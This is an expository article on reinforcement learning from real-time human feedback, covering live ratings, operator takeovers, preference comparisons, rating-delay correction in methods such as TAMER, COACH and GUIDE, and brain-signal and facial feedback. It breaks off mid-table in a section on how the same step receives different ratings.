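# Real-time human feedback for reinforcement learning: dense rewards from live ratings, and learned models that replace the rater

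## Sparse rewards and what a watching person can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The reward usually follows a rule fixed in advance, such as the scoring of a game. With real-time human feedback, a person watches the program as it learns and rates its behaviour as it happens. The program learns from these ratings as well as, or instead of, the fixed reward. This approach is most attractive when the fixed reward gives the program almost no information until it completes the task.

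### Agents, returns and values

The agent is the program that learns. At each time step, it faces a situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. Often the agent receives only images of part of the state, and its policy is a neural network that turns those images into actions. An episode is one run, from a starting position to success or time-out.

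The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step until it arrives. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) set γ to 0.99 in *GUIDE*, a system for learning from live ratings that they tested with 50 people. At that value, a reward 30 steps away keeps about 74% of its weight and a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5%.

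The quantity that most methods try to learn is the action value, the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \;\middle|\; s, a \,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward immediately after the action, $r_2$ is the reward one step later, and so on. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over random outcomes.

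An agent with a perfect Q would take the action with the highest value. In practice, the agent has to estimate Q from experience. It moves its estimate for the current step towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next step.

When there are only a few possible actions, the agent can compare Q for each one. When an action is a pair of coordinates, there are too many to list, so actor-critic methods use two networks. The critic estimates Q. The actor outputs an action, and training shifts it towards actions for which the critic's estimate is higher. GUIDE builds on an algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) describes DDPG as an actor-critic method for continuous actions that stores past steps in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly.

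### Why Find Treasure is slow to learn

In Find Treasure, one of the three tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, the agent has to reach a treasure in a maze. It receives an overhead picture showing only the parts of the maze it has explored, beginning with a square around its starting point. The agent chooses the next location to head for, and a simple planning program moves it there. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure, and an episode lasts at most 15 seconds.

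The agent gets a reward at every step, but the reward is effectively sparse because it is the same −1 whether the agent turns into an unexplored corridor or walks back into a dead end. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), a follow-up that uses the same tasks, equates ten consecutive rated moments with five seconds, which would make a full episode about thirty decisions long. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that reaches the treasure on its twelfth step scores −2. An agent that searches nearly the whole maze without finding the treasure scores about −30, and so does one that circles its starting square until time runs out. Until the first success, the critic can learn only that each step lowers the score.

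After its first success, the agent still has to work out which of its dozen moves deserve the credit, a problem called credit assignment. The critic's estimate for the final move improves at once, but its estimates for earlier moves improve over many rounds of training, as the estimates feed into one another. From a single lucky run, the agent can't tell the turn that opened the right corridor from the detour before it. Discounting adds little to the problem here, because a treasure thirty steps away still counts for three quarters of its value.

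Physical robots have the same difficulty, and every minute of their practice costs money. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested SERL, a training system that starts from recorded demonstrations and rewards only success. Even with 20 demonstrations, the robot failed all 50 attempts at inserting a plug after 8 minutes of training, and all 50 at hanging up a hanger after 33 minutes. The paper's new method, which automatically steers the robot back on course, succeeded in all 50 attempts at both tasks after the same training times. SERL might well have succeeded with longer training. Still, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists sparse and delayed rewards among the field's central obstacles.

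An engineer can address sparse rewards by writing a dense reward, which gives the agent information at nearly every step. For Find Treasure, Zhang and colleagues wrote one that rewarded the agent for exploring while the treasure was out of view and for getting closer once it was visible. Adding such a reward to the original is called reward shaping. It works well when someone knows the task well and has time for trial and error, but for many tasks there is no such person. Someone watching the agent on a screen can supply similar feedback without programming. They can see that the agent has just wasted four seconds in a corridor it had already searched, even if they don't know where the treasure is.

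### Four kinds of human input

The most direct help a person can give is a demonstration of the task. The program either copies the person's actions or infers a reward that would explain them. The person needs skill at the task and a way to control the agent. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) points out that an expert may not be available, or for a hard task may not exist, and that a program trained to mimic someone typically gets no better than that person.

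In a takeover, the agent acts on its own until the person takes the controls. The usual reference point is HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator watches the arm and corrects its mistakes with a SpaceMouse, a desk-mounted controller that moves in three dimensions. The reward is sparse because a trained classifier grants it only when the task is complete. With the operator's help, the arms reached near-perfect success in 1 to 2.5 hours on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard.

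To take over from a robot, a person has to watch closely, step in at the right time and control the robot well, and people aren't especially good at controlling it. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and rarely in response to a single bad action. Their corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations when judged against a reference policy that the researchers trained for each task. Taking over is itself hard on humanoid robots, because the operator has to control a whole body and two dexterous hands. *ROVE* (2026) describes the resulting corrections as often hesitant or plainly wrong.

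Some people can recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. For them Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, devised a method built on comparing recorded clips. The person sees two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A neural network $\hat r$ learns to assign a reward to every observation *o* and action *a* such that the preferred clips $\sigma$ tend to add up to more:

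$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If the two sums are equal, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 50%; if the first sum is larger by 1, it is 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these predictions fit the person's answers, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent learns from $\hat r$ as an ordinary reward, and its new behaviour provides new clips. The system sends the person the pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagree most, though this selection made results worse on some tasks.

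Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. A whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time and covered less than 1% of what the agent did. Warnell and colleagues estimate that the agent needed around 10 million simulator steps, compared with a few thousand for their own live-rating method. Ji and Chen call clip comparison an offline method and unsuitable for an agent that must adapt in real time. "Offline" is slightly inaccurate, since the contractors of Christiano and colleagues answered during training, which helped. But the objection about pace holds, because a single agent learning in front of a single person doesn't have a stock of clips to pair up.

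That leaves the live rating. The person watches the agent and scores it, with one of a few fixed values or, in GUIDE, by moving a mouse along a scale from −1 to 1. The rater never touches the controls and needn't know how the agent works. The 50 participants whom Zhang and colleagues recruited had no training in the tasks or the algorithms. There is also fairly direct evidence that judging can outrun performing: in the experiments of Warnell and colleagues, people often trained an agent to beat their own scores at the Atari game Bowling. (Most people could presumably steer through the Find Treasure maze themselves, so that task tests live rating without really needing it.)

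Live rating requires less skill, but the person has to keep watching and scoring. The agent can learn from a low score that something was bad, but not what to do instead. Ji and Chen argue that raters also change their standards, rewarding an agent early on for merely exploring and later marking it down for the same behaviour, once they expect it to head for the goal. Rating recorded clips would ease the time pressure, but nobody would be there to steer the agent while it learns. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses this approach, with participants scoring 200-step clips in a session of about an hour.

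### From TAMER to Pref-GUIDE

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. It let people with no expertise train an agent through live ratings, though only on tasks that a few variables could describe. In 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues introduced COACH in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, after finding that people's ratings depend on what the agent currently tends to do. They used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Clip comparison was first used with modern neural networks the same year. Deep TAMER (2018) used deep networks to learn from live ratings, so that the agent could work from game images. GUIDE (2024) turned ratings on a continuous scale into a reward and trained a model to keep giving ratings after the person had left. Pref-GUIDE (2025) used the ratings from GUIDE's participants and changed how that model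 learns from them.

### Live rating and takeovers in 2026

Takeovers now look like the standard way to bring a person into reinforcement learning on physical robot arms, and they are also used with large general-purpose robot models. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) combines autonomous practice, reward labels from people and takeovers. On tasks that included making espresso and folding laundry, this combination roughly halved failures and more than doubled throughput in some of the harder cases. *BEE* (2026) refines robot models of this type by keeping the policy close to the human's corrections where those are consistent and letting it deviate where they vary.

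The standing complaint about takeover training is the labour it requires. It ties one operator to one robot and wears the operator out, according to *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026), and much of that year's research tries to automate the operator's role. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cut human interventions by 57% compared with earlier takeover systems and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Liu and colleagues' automatic steering, derived from one demonstration, needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned model determines when to step in, what to do and when to give control back, and the human remains only as a safety backstop. GUIDE had already used a learned model in much the same way to take over the human's ratings.

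The two approaches also overlap, because a person's takeover can be turned into a number in the reward, as a rating is. An earlier method called RLIF assigns a negative reward at the moment a person steps in. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead add a bonus to the person's corrective actions, so that the agent explores in that direction without having to copy a flawed correction.

Live rating remains a smaller line of work, much of it in simulation. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found 20 publications from 2020 to 2025 in which people's feedback trained a robot and the researchers measured effects on both the people and the robot. Seven collected binary or scalar ratings of some kind, and seven collected preferences. Ten of the 20 were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. These counts can't be used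 to compare how common ratings and takeovers are, because the search terms included "user reward" and "user preference" but not "intervention".

Some researchers now take feedback from the rater's brain activity, so the rater doesn't need a mouse. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses an observer's brain activity to estimate whether the robot's current action looks like a mistake, and adds the result to a sparse task reward. The success rate rose from 22% to 37% at the best weighting and fell to 14% at the heaviest. Standard deviations were above 30 percentage points throughout, so neither change is strong evidence yet. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) takes a similar approach using blood-flow signals from the brain.

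Takeovers are not generally better than live ratings. HIL-SERL learned on real arms that an operator could drive, and GUIDE learned in simulated games from untrained people, so success rates from one are a poor guide to the other. With a competent operator and a usable controller, a takeover gives the agent more than a rating does, since it shows a way out and can prevent damage. The case for live ratings is strongest when either is missing.

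### Training in two phases

No one can rate an agent for as long as it needs to learn, so Zhang and colleagues split training into two phases. In the human phase, which lasts ten minutes in Find Treasure, the agent's reward at each step is the person's rating plus the task reward. Meanwhile, a separate network, the learned rater, learns to predict the ratings from what the agent observed and did. In the automated phase, the learned rater replaces the person and rates every step while the agent trains for another ten minutes. Ji and Chen, who call this the post-human-guidance phase, consider it critical for using the method at scale, because continuous supervision by a person costs too much to sustain.

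Errors can arise at each stage and carry over into later ones. A rating arrives a second or so after the behaviour that prompted it, so the system has to match it to the right step. The system then has to interpret the rating, for example as a reward for that step or as a judgement of everything likely to follow from it. The rating must also be on the same scale as the task's own rewards of −1 and +10. Finally, the learned rater, trained on ten minutes of one person's ratings, has to score behaviour that the person never saw, while the agent keeps changing its behaviour to score higher.

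## Collecting ratings and matching them to the right moments

The rater has to turn an opinion into a number while the agent keeps moving, and the system then has to work out which moment the rating refers to. The input device affects both tasks, because it limits how finely ratings can differ and draws the rater's attention away from the agent.

### Buttons, repeated presses and a hovering mouse

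The simplest device is a set of buttons for good, neutral and bad, which the system records as 1, 0 and −1. In *CREW*, a paper on the software platform that GUIDE runs on, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) gave 50 participants only two buttons, positive and negative, and told them to click constantly. Anyone can learn to use buttons in a minute, but raters can't mark a move as slightly better than the last one, and they have to think about which button to press while watching the agent. Zhang and colleagues give both problems as reasons for abandoning buttons in GUIDE.

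MacGlashan and colleagues widened the range of button ratings by adding up repeated presses. The trainer of their TurtleBot held a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1, so three quick presses of the +1 button made +3. Repeated presses take time, however, and the robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so a half-second burst would span 15 choices.

At every step, GUIDE reads a rating from where the rater's mouse hovers over a window on the screen, instead of using buttons. Zhang and colleagues argue that hovering interrupts the rater less than clicking and captures finer judgements. As evidence, they show one participant's ratings on one task, where the mouse ratings spread across the scale and the button ratings could take only a few values. Some of that spread, though, comes from unsteady hands or indecision. Ji and Chen, working with the same recordings, treat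 two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. That would still leave about twenty distinguishable levels, compared with two or three for buttons.

GUIDE's experiments can't show how much the mouse contributed. They compared GUIDE with a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions, which used buttons but also treated the delay and the meaning of a rating differently.

A slider can offer the same range without the time pressure if the agent waits for each rating. MacGlashan and colleagues used one in an online study in which people trained a virtual dog to cross a grid. After each one-tile move, the participant set the slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats, so there was no delay to correct for. Most agents can't wait for each rating, but some can slow down. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement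 Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran the game Minecraft at a fifth of its normal speed to give trainers time to react. Their system, Deep COACH, is a version of COACH for agents that learn from images.

### What a missing rating means

Raters pause, and systems handle the gaps differently. Deep TAMER leaves a step out of its training data if no rating follows within a few seconds, though its network keeps learning from stored ratings. COACH treats silence as a rating of zero, which leaves the policy unchanged because the policy update is proportional to the rating. Pressing a "neutral" button would therefore have no effect in COACH, but it would train Deep TAMER's network to predict 0 for that behaviour.

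Treating silence as a zero rating is more harmful when the system adds ratings to a task reward. Suppose a rater gives +1 for each of ten good moves, then stops pressing because the agent seems to have learned. The agent's reward drops by 1 per step although its behaviour hasn't changed.

With GUIDE's mouse, the last rating stays in effect until the rater moves the mouse. A mouse resting at 0.6 supplies 0.6 at every step, even if the rater has looked away. This avoids the sudden drop to zero, and the rater doesn't have to repeat a judgement that hasn't changed. However, inattention is harder to detect than with clicking, because a rater who stops moving the mouse leaves what looks like a steady opinion instead of a visible gap in the record.

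### Fixed shifts and fading traces

Ratings come after the behaviour they judge for two reasons. The rater needs time to react, usually 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. The rater may also wait to see how an action turns out, and the length of that wait depends on the task. In bowling, for example, a rater may reasonably wait until the ball reaches the pins.

GUIDE handles the delay by moving every rating back a fixed 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in its two maze tasks, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, the second of which has the agent chase a moving opponent. At two steps per second, GUIDE assigns a maze rating to the step two places earlier. Zhang and colleagues consider a constant delay a reasonable assumption for a continuous signal. That seems plausible, since a rater whose hand is already on the mouse doesn't have to decide whether to press anything. But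 they chose the two values in preliminary trials with themselves as raters and applied them to all 50 participants, while acknowledging that delays differ between people.

If a participant in the maze actually takes 1.5 seconds to react, GUIDE credits each rating to the step after the one the participant was rating. This hardly matters along a corridor, where neighbouring steps deserve similar ratings, but at a junction the praise for a good turn goes to whatever the agent did next.

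COACH combines a shorter shift with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent decisions in which older ones count for less. At each step the system updates the trace *e* and then changes the policy's parameters θ:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to change θ to make the action taken *d* steps ago more likely. The rating is *f*, and α sets the size of the change. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on older decisions shrinks. A positive rating makes all the decisions in the trace more likely, with the largest effect on recent ones.

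On the TurtleBot, *d* was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, the bottom of the reaction-time range. The trace accounts for longer delays. For ratings of +1 and −1, MacGlashan and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which halves a decision's weight every 0.45 seconds. A decision made 0.8 seconds before the rating therefore has about 40% of the weight of one made 0.2 seconds before it. The +4 button used a λ of 0.9999, which gives a half-life of nearly four minutes. Since each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, pressing +4 rewarded nearly everything the robot had done in the session. The trainer used this deliberately. The robot had learned to follow a ball, so the trainer used one to lead it to a cylinder, then pressed +4 to reinforce the whole journey.

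Arumugam and colleagues needed a longer shift of one step, which lasted just over a second in their slowed-down Minecraft. They say the right shift depends on the trainer and the task.

### Deep TAMER's weights

A fixed shift commits the system to one delay. Deep TAMER instead assumes a probability distribution over delays, with density $g$, and weights each recent step by the probability that the rater meant it. If a step began at time $b$ and ended at time $c$, and a rating arrived at time $T$, the step gets the weight

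$$w = \int_{T-c}^{T-b} g(x)\, dx$$

The lower limit is the time from the end of the step to the rating, and the upper limit is the time from the start of the step to the rating. A network $\hat H$ learns to predict the rating *h* for each state and action by minimizing $w\,[\hat H(s,a) - h]^2$, so a step with twice the weight has twice the influence.

Warnell and colleagues used a uniform distribution of delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which has a density of 1/3.8 per second. Suppose each step lasts half a second and a rating arrives at 10.0 seconds. If the rating refers to the latest step, from 9.5 to 10.0, the delay is between 0 and 0.5 seconds. Only 0.3 seconds of that is within the permitted range, so the step's weight is 0.3/3.8, or 0.079. The seven steps before it are entirely within the range, so each gets 0.5/3.8, or 0.132. Steps before 6.0 seconds get zero weight, and the eight nonzero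 weights add up to 1.

Warnell and colleagues also tried a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested for the original TAMER, Gamma(2.0, 0.28). If its two numbers are the usual shape and scale, it peaks at a delay of 0.28 seconds, averages 0.56 seconds and has a thin tail of longer delays. For the same rating, it gives very different weights:

| Step | Delay it implies | Uniform, 0.2 to 4 s | Gamma(2.0, 0.28) |
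|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5–10.0 s | 0–0.5 s | 0.079 | 0.533 |
| 9.0–9.5 s | 0.5–1.0 s | 0.132 | 0.339 |
| 8.5–9.0 s | 1.0–1.5 s | 0.132 | 0.099 |
| 8.0–8.5 s | 1.5–2.0 s | 0.132 | 0.024 |
| 6.0–8.0 s (four steps together) | 2.0–4.0 s | 0.526 | 0.006 |

Nine people trained agents to play Bowling with the uniform weights and eight with the gamma weights, and the agents with uniform weights scored better. Warnell and colleagues think this is because raters tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, which was two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The uniform distribution puts about half its weight on delays of that length, compared with less than 1% for the gamma distribution. With gamma weights, the network learned mainly from moments when the ball was already beyond the agent's control.

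The comparison was small and covered one game, but the weights are so lopsided that the result is easy to believe. It doesn't show that the uniform distribution is better in general. If raters respond within a second, a window of nearly four seconds would put most of the weight on steps they weren't rating.

Warnell and colleagues give the lower end of the uniform range as 0.2 seconds when they describe the method and as 0.28 when they report this comparison. The difference has a negligible effect. With 0.28, the latest step in the example gets 0.059 instead of 0.079, and each full step gets 0.134 instead of 0.132.

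The upper end of the window matters more, and later users of Deep TAMER shortened it. Arumugam and colleagues used 2 seconds in Minecraft, and Zhang and colleagues used 1 second in the mazes. The 1-second limit fits poorly with the 1-second shift that Zhang and colleagues used for their own system, GUIDE, on the same tasks. If maze ratings typically lag by about a second, many must lag by more, and a window that ends at 1 second misses the steps they refer to. This may have put Deep TAMER at some disadvantage, unless people press buttons faster than they move a mouse.

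### How many ratings a session yields

Deep TAMER's raters typically gave on the order of 1,000 ratings in 15 minutes. That is a round figure, since Warnell and colleagues also report about one rating per 25 steps at roughly 20 steps a second, which would make 720. Each rating applies with some weight to 76 steps. At one rating every 1.25 seconds, about three ratings apply to a typical step, and they may disagree.

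GUIDE collects two samples per second, so ten minutes in a maze yields about 1,200. Each sample consists of three consecutive images, the agent's actions and one rating. Zhang, Ji and Chen report that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on the same platform made a matching 1,200 updates in ten minutes of either maze task. Bowling yields about 600 samples, based on the five minutes of feedback per person that Ji and Chen report.

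These totals overstate how much information GUIDE's sessions contain. Two samples half a second apart show nearly the same scene and usually record nearly the same mouse position. If a rater forms a new opinion every three seconds, they make 200 separate judgements in ten minutes, however many samples the system stores. Deep COACH's trainers gave fewer than 100 ratings in 10 to 15 minutes, and the agent still learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. But the trainers were two of the system's designers, and a novice might have needed to give more ratings.

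### Reading brain signals and faces

People also react to mistakes without meaning to report them. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) distinguish three kinds of feedback: explicit, such as button presses; implicit, such as facial expressions and tone of voice; and intrinsic, which comes from biological signals. Using implicit or intrinsic feedback would free the rater's hands and attention.

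The main biological signal in this research is the error-related potential, a brief change in voltage when someone notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. Electrodes on the scalp record it by electroencephalography (EEG). Poole and Lee describe a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. A computer filters the recording, cuts out a short window and passes it to a trained classifier.

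In principle this would nearly solve the delay problem. *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* gives the latency as 250 to 500 milliseconds, depending on task complexity, and that quarter-second spread is small compared with GUIDE's half-second steps. But the decoder usually has to be given the moment at which to check the signal. In most experiments the mistake has a definite start because the researchers programmed it. When an agent drifts into a dead end, there may be no single moment when the observer notices a mistake.

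In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) turned the signal into a continuous rating. They used existing recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. After filtering the recordings and cutting them into two-second windows, they trained a small neural network, EEGNet, to estimate the probability *p* that a window contained an error response. The reward was 1 − *p*. They tested the network on a person whose recordings it had not trained on. Accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people and barely above chance for some. They simulated live feedback by replaying the recordings, so the people whose brain signals supplied the reward never saw the agent that learned from it. The experiment therefore tests the decoder and the learning rule, but not whether people produce usable signals while watching an agent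 that is still learning.

Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 articles and found average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. The lowest figure came from a test on two people. In most of the studies the robot erred in 20% to 35% of trials, so a detector that never reported an error would be right 65% to 80% of the time. An accuracy of 75% could therefore be good or no better than that detector's, depending on whether the researchers balanced the two kinds of trial.

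All 13 articles describe laboratory work, and two are directly relevant to long rating sessions. In one, a demanding mental calculation weakened the response to a robot's unexpected stops. In the other, participants helped a robot search a large virtual maze, and some became bored in the second half, when their error responses shrank. Raters who watch an agent fail at Find Treasure for ten minutes are in a similar situation.

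Cameras are less intrusive than electrodes, but results from faces vary even more. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, recorded 240 conversations between 40 people and a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. Models based on the participants' facial expressions did barely better than chance. The same approach recognised confusion in short clips of people with very expressive faces. Human judges watching the conversations also found only about half of the planted mistakes. The most likely explanation is that people often notice a mistake but don't show it.

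By contrast, *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), which covers robots outside the laboratory, reports that 97.67% of their errors drew a reaction. In 58.14% of cases, people volunteered information about what had gone wrong. These reactions included speech, which is much easier to interpret than a frown. The 97.67% also doesn't measure how often people reacted when the robot had made no error, and a detector needs such reactions to be rare.

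Models that detect errors from people's reactions do better when they learn one person's habits. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), models trained on individual participants detected errors with 93.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 74% when models trained on reactions to a first error were tested on reactions to later ones. An agent in training makes hundreds of errors, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) studied bystanders, whose position is closer to a rater's. They used a neck-worn camera pointed at the chin to reconstruct the wearer's expression and head movements. Their detector outperformed standard face-reading software and ordinary video, and it also generalised especially well within the same participant.

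Researchers and participants may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a robot that paused for seven seconds during a packing task while holding a pair of earbuds. The researchers had programmed the pause as an error but expected that some participants wouldn't see it as one. If a detector doesn't flag an error in such a case, it may be correctly reflecting the participant's view. Button presses like those Janssens and colleagues collected are therefore a valuable check, even in a system meant to work without them.

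Explicit ratings remain the safer choice for an agent in a game, because a person alone at a screen has even less reason to react with facial expressions than someone talking to a robot. EEG could add information about when a rater noticed something, if the rater is willing to wear the cap.

### How to spot a wrong delay

A wrong delay is easy to miss because the ratings still arrive and their average stays the same, but it reduces the contrast between one step and the next. Arumugam and colleagues saw this when they trained Deep TAMER in Minecraft. The windows of successive ratings overlapped, so a rating meant for a left or right turn also counted towards an adjacent turn in the opposite direction, and the agent ended up looping between the two. Other signs of a wrong delay would be an agent that reliably repeats whatever follows a good move, or a learned rater that gives high scores to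 bowling pins already falling, whatever the throw.

If the system stored the time of each rating, researchers can test the delay without collecting new data. They can match the ratings to steps again with shifts of 0, 0.5, 1 second and so on, train a learned rater on each version, and compare the prediction errors on episodes left out of training. If one participant's error is clearly lowest at 1.5 seconds, GUIDE's delay setting for the maze is too short for that person.

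This test can mislead when outcomes come late. In Bowling, the image of the fallen pins predicts the rating better than the throw does, so the test would favour a short delay, but the agent needs the rating attached to the throw. Such tasks require training agents with different delays and comparing their scores, as Warnell and colleagues did.

Researchers can also measure delay directly by having the agent make an obvious mistake at preset moments, such as turning back just before reaching the treasure, and timing how long each rater takes to move the mouse in response. The CREW platform already synchronises game events with mouse movements, gaze and EEG. GUIDE's participants also took a reflex test, clicking when a screen turned from yellow to green. They were waiting for that signal, so the test gives only a lower limit on the delay.

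Finally, researchers can find out how precisely they need to know the rating delay before they recruit anyone. They can use a scripted rater, a program that computes ratings from the known task, such as the dense reward that Zhang and colleagues wrote for the mazes. A scripted rater normally responds immediately, but researchers could delay its ratings by exactly 1 second and train agents with assumed delays of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. This would show how much each mismatch reduces performance on the task.

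## Deciding what a rating means

Suppose an agent in Find Treasure backs out of a dead end and the rater gives it +1. Once a system has matched the rating to the right step, it can use that number in at least four ways. TAMER learns to predict the person's ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. COACH treats the +1 as a judgment of how backing out compares with what the agent usually does, and makes backing out more likely. A method called Advise treats it as possibly mistaken evidence that backing out was the right action. GUIDE makes it part of the reward, so the agent also learns to value actions that lead to further +1s.

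People stop praising a skill once the agent has mastered it, and they praise a poor action if it improves on the last one. As a result, these methods learn different things from the same ratings. They would often learn the same behaviour if the rater scored every action by one fixed standard.

### TAMER and Deep TAMER: predicting the score

Knox and Stone, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), built TAMER on the assumption that the rater has a fixed rule in mind, $H(s,a)$, which gives a score to each action *a* in each state *s*. The agent builds an estimate of that rule, $\hat H$, by adjusting its parameters *w* after each rating *h*:

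$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\,h - \hat H_w(s,a)\,]\,\nabla_w \hat H_w(s,a), \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat H_w(s,a)$$

The first formula moves the prediction towards the rating by an amount that depends on the learning rate α. The second is the policy, which takes the action with the highest prediction.

Poole and Lee point out that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. The agent doesn't look ahead, so the rater has to. A step towards the exit of a dead end should get a high score because of where it leads, even though the agent is still in a bad place. If the rater marks down every step until the agent is back in the open, the ratings don't teach TAMER to prefer the way out.

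TAMER learns quickly because it doesn't have to work out long-term values. Poole and Lee report that in its early tests it was ahead of SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm, at first, but SARSA(λ) performed better in the long run. The original TAMER also predicted ratings with a linear model, which is too simple for game images.

Deep TAMER replaces the linear model with a neural network. A network that reads images normally needs far more data than one person can supply, so Warnell and colleagues trained most of it before the rater arrived. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder learns to rebuild it. The encoder compressed the two latest Bowling screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. They trained the autoencoder on images from an agent acting at random, so this stage needed no ratings. They then dropped the decoder and froze the encoder's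 76,035 parameters.

The ratings train only a small network on top of the encoder, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions. That leaves fewer than 2,000 parameters to learn. The encoder may keep what helps it redraw the screen instead of what the rater cares about. For example, an agent that moves at random through a maze would produce few pictures of the treasure for the encoder to learn from.

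During training, Deep TAMER repeats these steps:

1. The agent reads the screen and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.
2. When a rating arrives, the system pairs it with each recent step it might refer to, using the delay weights described earlier. It stores the pairs in a replay buffer and updates the network on them at once.
3. After every ten steps, the system draws several old ratings from the buffer, along with their steps, and updates the network again.

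In 100 steps of Bowling, the network typically makes four updates from new ratings and ten from stored ones. The immediate updates let raters see an effect, and the stored ratings let the network learn from each rating many times. Deep TAMER doesn't explore deliberately. It tries a different action only when an update has pushed the prediction for the action it ranks highest below that for another.

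Deep TAMER also changed how the model uses a rating that covers several steps. Suppose a rating of 0 applies equally to two steps, with predictions of +1 and −1. The original TAMER compares the rating with the weighted sum of the predictions, which is also 0, so it changes nothing. Deep TAMER's weighted squared loss compares the rating with each prediction separately and pulls both towards 0. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what raters mean, but they didn't test the change on its own.

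In the mazes, there are too many possible actions for the agent to compare. To test GUIDE against Deep TAMER there, Zhang and colleagues built an actor-critic version, with critic *F*, actor *A* and rating *f*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \lVert F(s, A(s)) - f \rVert, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -F(s, A(s))$$

As in DDPG, the algorithm GUIDE builds on, the actor learns to output actions that the critic scores highly. Unlike DDPG's critic, though, this one learns to predict only the rating, without adding an estimate of the next step's value.

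### The same step, three different ratings

The fixed rule *H* is an assumption about people. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it by having people rate the same step taken by learners with different histories. This was a better test than earlier studies, which had found that trainers give fewer ratings as training goes on, because fatigue could have explained that decline.

This was the purpose of the virtual-dog study. Participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had to teach the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The dog's behaviour was in fact a script, and nothing the participants did could change it. The researchers told each participant that previous training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and in the first two runs the dog behaved accordingly. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright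 dogs avoided them by a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. These are the ratings for the first step of that run, on the slider from −50 to 50:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
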